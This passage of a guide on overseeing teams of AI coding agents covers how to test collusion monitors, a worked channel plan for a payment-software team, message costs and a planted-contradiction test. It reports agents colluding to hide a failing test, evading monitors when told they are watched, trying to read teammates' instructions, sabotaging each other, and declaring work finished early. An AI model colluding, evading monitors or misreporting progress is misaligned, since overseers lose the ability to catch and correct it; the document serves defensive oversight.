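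The method used by Rose and colleagues had the same weakness. Given a colluder and an agent that had refused, it gave the colluder the higher score 46% of the time, about as often as guessing would. Mohsin and Rahman then trained a probe with refusing agents among its honest examples, and it could tell the two apart almost perfectly. But when they removed the instruction and the private messages from the text the model was processing, the probe gave the colluder the higher score only 61% of the time, so it too had relied mostly on the instruction.

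Detecting instructions can still be useful, for example if an attacker has slipped one into a file the overseer has not read. But an alarm does not prove that the agent obeyed the instruction.

Monitors should be compared at the same false-alarm rate, since any monitor catches more collusion if it raises more alarms. The overseer should first decide how many alarms people can investigate, then use honest exchanges to set the monitor's threshold, and then measure how much collusion it catches. With a limit of 1% false alarms, Mohsin and Rahman's best probe caught 86% of attempts. A probe trained to detect the decisions of agents that were free to join or refuse caught 45%.

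Checking a low false-alarm rate takes many honest examples. If a monitor's true rate is 3% and the overseer tests it on 100 honest exchanges, there is about a 19% chance that it raises at most one false alarm and appears to meet a 1% limit. The rate can also change with the type of work. When Mohsin and Rahman moved a probe from committee decisions to code reviews, its false-alarm rate rose from 1% to 2.5%, and in the other direction it rose to 4%. The overseer should therefore set the monitor's threshold using the team's own honest messages.

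The overseer also has to choose between counting every attempt and counting only successes. Of the 1,000 attempts, 412 succeeded, meaning that all the colluders voted for the worse option. Counting only these makes the test too easy if the monitor can see the votes, because flagging any committee with a vote for that option separates colluding committees from the others almost perfectly. The same rule detects nothing before the vote. AI models that read the discussion picked out the colluding committee from a pair 97% of the time after the vote, but 67% of the time before it.

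A test of a monitor meant to prevent harm should count every attempt at misuse, whether or not it succeeds, and should end before the damage is done. If the fixer and the tester agree to hide a failing test and the lead happens to rerun it, the developer still needs to know about the agreement. Counting only successful attempts is reasonable for a tool that investigates accidents afterwards.

Monitors that read only the committee's public discussion caught between 10% and 25% of attempts at the 1% limit. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the worse option before the vote, so those monitors had little to find. A simple word-count classifier caught 20% of attempts from the public messages and 49% from the agents' instructions and private messages. The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the private messages, but it suggests that a monitor should read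 the private channels as well.

A final check is to tell the agents that a monitor is watching. In Mohsin and Rahman's test, this reduced the share of collusion attempts the monitor caught from 87% to 71%, and to 55% when the colluders also had instructions to evade it. All these tests used fairly small models, and one person wrote the scenarios, so the percentages may not apply to a commercial coding team.

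### How many alarms are right

When collusion is rare, even a good monitor raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a team of agents has 10,000 exchanges and 10 of them involve collusion. A monitor that catches 80% of those finds 8. If it also flags 1% of the 9,990 honest exchanges, it raises about 100 false alarms. The overseer then receives about 108 alarms, of which about 7% are correct.

A balanced test hides this problem. With 1,000 collusive exchanges and 1,000 honest ones, the same monitor would raise 810 alarms, and 800 of them, or about 99%, would be right. That percentage is higher only because collusion is far more common in the test.

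Reducing false alarms helps a great deal, as the table shows for the team with 10 bad exchanges in 10,000.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Correct alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 8 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8 | 44% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 8 | 89% |

The table assumes that the monitor catches 80% of bad exchanges at every threshold, but a stricter threshold normally misses more. Mohsin and Rahman's best probe caught 86% of attempts at a 1% false alarm rate and 70% at a 0.1% rate. At those rates, the overseer could expect to find 8 or 9 of the 10 bad exchanges by investigating about 108 alarms, or 7 of them by investigating about 17. If each alarm takes ten minutes, the first option takes 18 hours and the second less than three.

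The stricter setting makes sense if nobody has 18 hours. The looser one may be worth the time if a single missed exchange could do serious harm, or if a second check can quickly dismiss most false alarms. That check has to use different evidence, such as the files the agents changed, because a similar monitor reading the same messages would probably make many of the same mistakes.

Only 7% of the alarms are right, so software that stopped the agents after every alarm would interrupt honest work about 100 times to catch 8 bad exchanges. It is better to have a person check each alarm first, and to pause only actions that would be hard to undo, such as deleting the test invoices. The monitor also misses 2 of the 10 bad exchanges, and reading a random sample is unlikely to find them, so the overseer needs to check the agents' work directly as well.

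## A worked channel plan for a team of eight agents

In this invented example, a company that sells subscriptions assigns eight agents to make its payment software handle partial refunds. A lead agent divides the work. Four builders write the code for card payments, refunds, the company's accounts and customer emails. One agent tests the result and two review it. The overseer is an engineer who answers for the team and decides when the new version goes live.

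Seven teammates are a lot for one lead. Anthropic suggests starting with three to five teammates in Claude Code, so the engineer should first consider whether a smaller team could do the job. The lead should wait to start the reviewers until there is code to review, since agents with no work of their own tend to send the most messages.

### Who receives each message

The agents have a shared channel for broadcasts, a shared task list, direct messages, and a shared file of agreed interfaces, which are the rules for what one part of the program passes to another. The software that carries the messages saves a copy of each one where the overseer can read it and the agents can't.

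| Message type | Who receives it | Readable copy for the overseer | Keep for | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task claims | Everyone, through the task list | Yes | 12 months | Prevents two agents from doing the same job |
| Agreed interfaces | Everyone, through the shared file, with a direct message to the agents concerned | Yes, including earlier versions | As long as the code is in use, and at least 12 months | Gives everyone the same current rule |
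| Hazard warnings | Everyone, by broadcast, naming any agent that must act | Yes, with an immediate alert | 12 months | The sender may not know who is at risk |
| Routine status | The lead | Yes | 3 months | Other agents rarely need it |
| Passwords | Nobody; agents receive only the name of a stored login | The name and a log of its use, never the password | 12 months for the log | A password in a message would stay in contexts and transcripts |
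| Customer data | Only an agent that needs it, without names or full card numbers | A list of the fields shared, without their values | Data until the task ends, the list for 12 months | Limits what a leak could expose |
| Independent reviews | The lead, then everyone once both verdicts are in | Yes, including the first verdicts | 12 months | Stops one reviewer from copying the other |

The 12-month retention period comes from the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), the card industry's rules for companies that handle card data. It requires them to keep audit logs for at least a year, with the latest three months ready for immediate analysis, because intrusions often go unnoticed for a long time. The rule covers logs of who used which systems and data, not messages between agents. But someone investigating a wrong refund would need both,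 so it makes sense to keep both equally long. Routine status messages can be deleted sooner because the task list records much of the same progress.

The standard also requires a log entry whenever someone opens the logs or pauses logging, since intruders often turn logging off before they act. The overseer's copy needs the same protection.

**Task claims.** Locking each claimed task in the task list works better than posting a note, because the software refuses a second claim whatever the agent has read. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes two agents that submitted the same change to a program two minutes apart. The second agent had read the shared log at the start of its session, before the first submitted its change, and did not check again. It later posted a note claiming its next piece of work, but the two agents' work still overlapped, because the other agent would have learned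 of the claim only by rereading the notes. A lock doesn't prevent duplicate work if the lead lists the same task twice under different names.

The list should also show which tasks are ready to start. Early attempts at Anthropic's computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. Martin reports that moving to a platform where agents could look up which pieces were ready solved the problem.

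**Agreed interfaces.** Each interface needs one agent responsible for it, or it may never be settled, like the rounding rule that ten teams discussed without reaching a decision. Agents also have to keep to what they agreed. In *CooperBench* (2026), a test of cooperation between coding agents, agents broke commitments even when they had communicated well. *AECP* (2026) proposes checking each agent's code against its recorded commitments. The tester can do this by turning every entry in the interface file into an automatic check, for example that the refunds code always passes amounts in whole pence.

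**Passwords.** Suppose the refunds agent needs to log in to the card processor's test system. The lead sends the agent the name of a stored login, such as "refund-test". When the agent uses that name, separate software fetches the password, logs in, and records the agent, time, system and whether the login worked. The PCI Security Standards Council's *AI Principles*, its guidance on AI in payment systems, recommends giving AI systems their own limited credentials that people can easily trace and revoke. If all eight agents used one login, the overseer couldn't tell which of them had made a payment, and revoking the login would stop the whole team.

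Most tests can use made-up customer data. If a fault appears only with a real payment, the agent investigating it can work from a record with no name and a shortened card number.

**Independent reviews.** *Loop Engineering* (2026) warns that a reviewer who starts from the builder's assumptions may repeat the builder's conclusion. The reviewers should therefore receive the specification and the code but not the builders' explanations. This is another reason to keep the builders' discussions off the shared channel. Reviewers must state which version of the code each verdict covers, because later changes can make an approval out of date. They also need specific criteria because, according to Anthropic, an agent told only to check whether work is good will approve it without proper scrutiny.

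If the reviewers disagree, the overseer decides. Even if they agree, the release needs the overseer's approval, because the PCI Security Standards Council advises against giving AI systems any role that requires someone to accept formal responsibility.

### What the messages cost

Suppose each agent sends 20 messages a day, or 160 in total, and each message is 150 tokens long. That length is realistic, since Destefanis and Aste report about 71 messages and 10,500 message tokens per run for teams of eight on their distributed task, or roughly 150 tokens per message. The two averages cover slightly different sets of runs.

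A direct message has one reader, and a broadcast in a team of N agents has N − 1. If b is the share of messages that agents broadcast, then:

tokens read = messages × length × (1 + b × (N − 2))

If one message in ten goes to everyone, the team of eight sends 144 direct messages and 16 broadcasts. The direct messages take 21,600 tokens to read and the broadcasts take 16,800, for a total of 38,400. The table includes only the first time each agent reads a message.

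| Who receives the messages | 8 agents, 160 messages | 16 agents, 320 messages | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent each | 24,000 tokens | 48,000 tokens | 2 times |
| One in ten goes to everyone | 38,400 tokens | 115,200 tokens | 3 times |
| All go to everyone | 168,000 tokens | 720,000 tokens | 4.3 times |

If the smaller team broadcast everything, each agent would read 21,000 tokens of messages a day instead of 4,800. Most of the extra text would be irrelevant to its work, and the agent would keep rereading it. The added cost is a smaller problem. At GPT-5.6 Sol's price for new input, the team's daily total would rise from 15 cents for 38,400 tokens to 67 cents for 168,000.

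To keep the average reading per message the same as in the team of eight, the team of sixteen would have to broadcast only about one message in 23. That is 14 broadcasts a day across all sixteen agents, fewer than the team of eight made.

Splitting the larger team into two groups of eight, each with its own shared channel, is more practical. If every broadcast stays within its group, the total is 76,800 tokens, twice the figure for one team of eight. If a quarter of the broadcasts are hazard warnings that must reach everyone, the total rises to 86,400, still well below 115,200.

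A monitor that reads one copy of every message uses another 24,000 tokens for eight agents or 48,000 for sixteen. A person reading every message at a typical speed would need an hour and a quarter a day for eight agents or two and a half hours for sixteen.

### Testing the plan with a planted contradiction

Before the payment team touches the real system, the overseer can test it much as researchers tested airline crews in the party-line simulator studies.

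The overseer deliberately gives two agents contradictory instructions. It tells the refunds agent to pass on refund amounts with sales tax included, and the accounts agent to expect amounts without tax. Each instruction is reasonable by itself, but together they would make the company's accounts wrong by the tax on every refund. The agent writing customer emails also uses these amounts, so it has a reason to notice the contradiction if it hears from both agents.

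Before running the team, the overseer should give both instructions to one agent working alone. If that agent misses the contradiction, the contradiction is too subtle for the test. Anthropic made a similar comparison in its experiments on groups that had to combine facts. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time, so the groups did poorly because of how they shared and used information, not because the question was hard.

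The team then does the same work under two arrangements, one following the plan above and the other with no shared channel or interface file, so that agents make all their agreements by direct message. Everything else stays the same, including which code each agent can open. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) treats what agents can see of each other's work as a separate choice from how they communicate. If the overseer changed both at once, they could not tell which change had caused a difference in the results.

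The test must prevent the agents from opening each other's instructions, which Destefanis and Aste's agents often tried to do. An agent that read both sets of instructions would find the contradiction without overhearing anything. The test should also run on an isolated copy of the system with made-up customers, since Claude agents with contradictory orders have sabotaged each other's work.

The overseer scores each run in two ways:

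- **Did a third agent catch it?** As in the simulator studies, the possible results are that no other agent noticed, that one noticed but did nothing, or that one raised the problem before the code went into the main version. Only the last counts as a catch. If the refunds and accounts agents find the contradiction themselves, the overseer records that separately, because it doesn't show that anyone benefited from overhearing.
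- **Could the overseer reconstruct it?** A colleague who doesn't know about the contradiction gets the record and has an hour to find the two instructions, the agents that received them, and the first action based on each. Some of the records should come from runs with no contradiction, so that the colleague can't assume there is one to find.

One run of each arrangement would show very little. Suppose a third agent catches the contradiction 60% of the time with a shared channel and 30% of the time without one. In a single pair of runs, there is a 42% chance that only the team with the channel catches it, a 46% chance that both teams get the same result, and a 12% chance that only the team without the channel catches it.

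Destefanis and Aste put the margin of error on a success rate from ten runs at about 30 percentage points, as large as the difference in this example. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the overseer would need 40 to 50 runs of each arrangement. Ten runs of each would usually be enough to detect only a very large difference, such as 90% against 20%. The runs should also use several contradictions, or the result will apply only to sales tax.

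A company that can't afford that many runs can still learn from the second score. If the record leaves out the agents' starting instructions, it will leave them out in every run, so a few attempts at reconstruction should reveal the gap. The overseer should fix any gaps like this before the team starts real work.

If third agents rarely catch the contradiction under either arrangement, the shared channel does not protect the team from this kind of mistake. That would match the simulator, where no crew questioned the controller's missing turn instruction. The remedy is to rely on the agent responsible for the interface and the automatic checks, and to keep the shared channel for warnings.

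### Signs that the plan is failing

The record can also reveal problems once the team is working.

| Sign | What to look for in the record | Change to make |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated work | Two agents submit the same change or edit the same function | Lock claims, divide the files between agents, and have agents check the list again before submitting |
| Ignored broadcasts | An agent acts against a warning after receiving it | Name the agents that must act, require a reply, and send fewer broadcasts |
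| Decisions with no recorded message | An interface changes in the code but not in the shared file | Block the change until an agent records the decision, and look for channels nobody set up |
| Rising traffic on one link | Two agents exchange far more messages than they did earlier on similar work | Read the messages, then settle the interface, combine the two jobs or stop the exchange |

An agent that seems to ignore a broadcast may have received it too late, and the timestamps in the record will show whether it did. *CooperBench* found messages that arrived too late to affect decisions, unanswered questions, and channels full of repetitive status updates. Its results date from January 2026, so newer models may do better.

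A decision with no recorded message often has an innocent explanation. One agent may have decided alone, or relied on its own notes from an earlier session. *Loop Engineering* points out that such notes are hard for people to inspect and may not survive when the software shortens an agent's context or restarts it. But the agents may have agreed on something through comments in the code or a file outside the plan, and the overseer would then need to record those too.

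Normal traffic depends on the work. In Destefanis and Aste's teams of eight, the average agent repeatedly exchanged messages with five or six teammates when the team had to piece together one specification, but with only three when each agent's work fed into the next. A link's own history is therefore a better guide than a fixed limit. Across their runs, more messaging tended to go with failure, but the measures they examined explained only about a tenth of the variation. Trouble may also have caused the extra messages, so a busy link doesn't prove a fault, but it is a reason to read the messages.

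If the refunds and accounts agents are arguing about sales tax, the one responsible for the interface should decide. If the question keeps coming back, one agent can take over both jobs. If they are only replying to each other's replies, the exchange needs a stopping rule. Anthropic suggests a time limit, a set number of rounds without new findings, or an agent whose job is to decide when the team has enough. If the messages don't explain why the two agents need to talk so much, the overseer should check whether their choices are harming the rest of the team.

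A team that sends few messages can also be in trouble. Claude Code agents sometimes fail to mark a task as completed, which blocks every task that depends on it, and the lead sometimes declares the work finished too early. Anthropic lets developers attach a script that runs when an agent marks a task as complete and can refuse the change. For the payment team, that script should check that customers' refunds are going through the new version, because a server's reply that it has accepted the version does not prove this.
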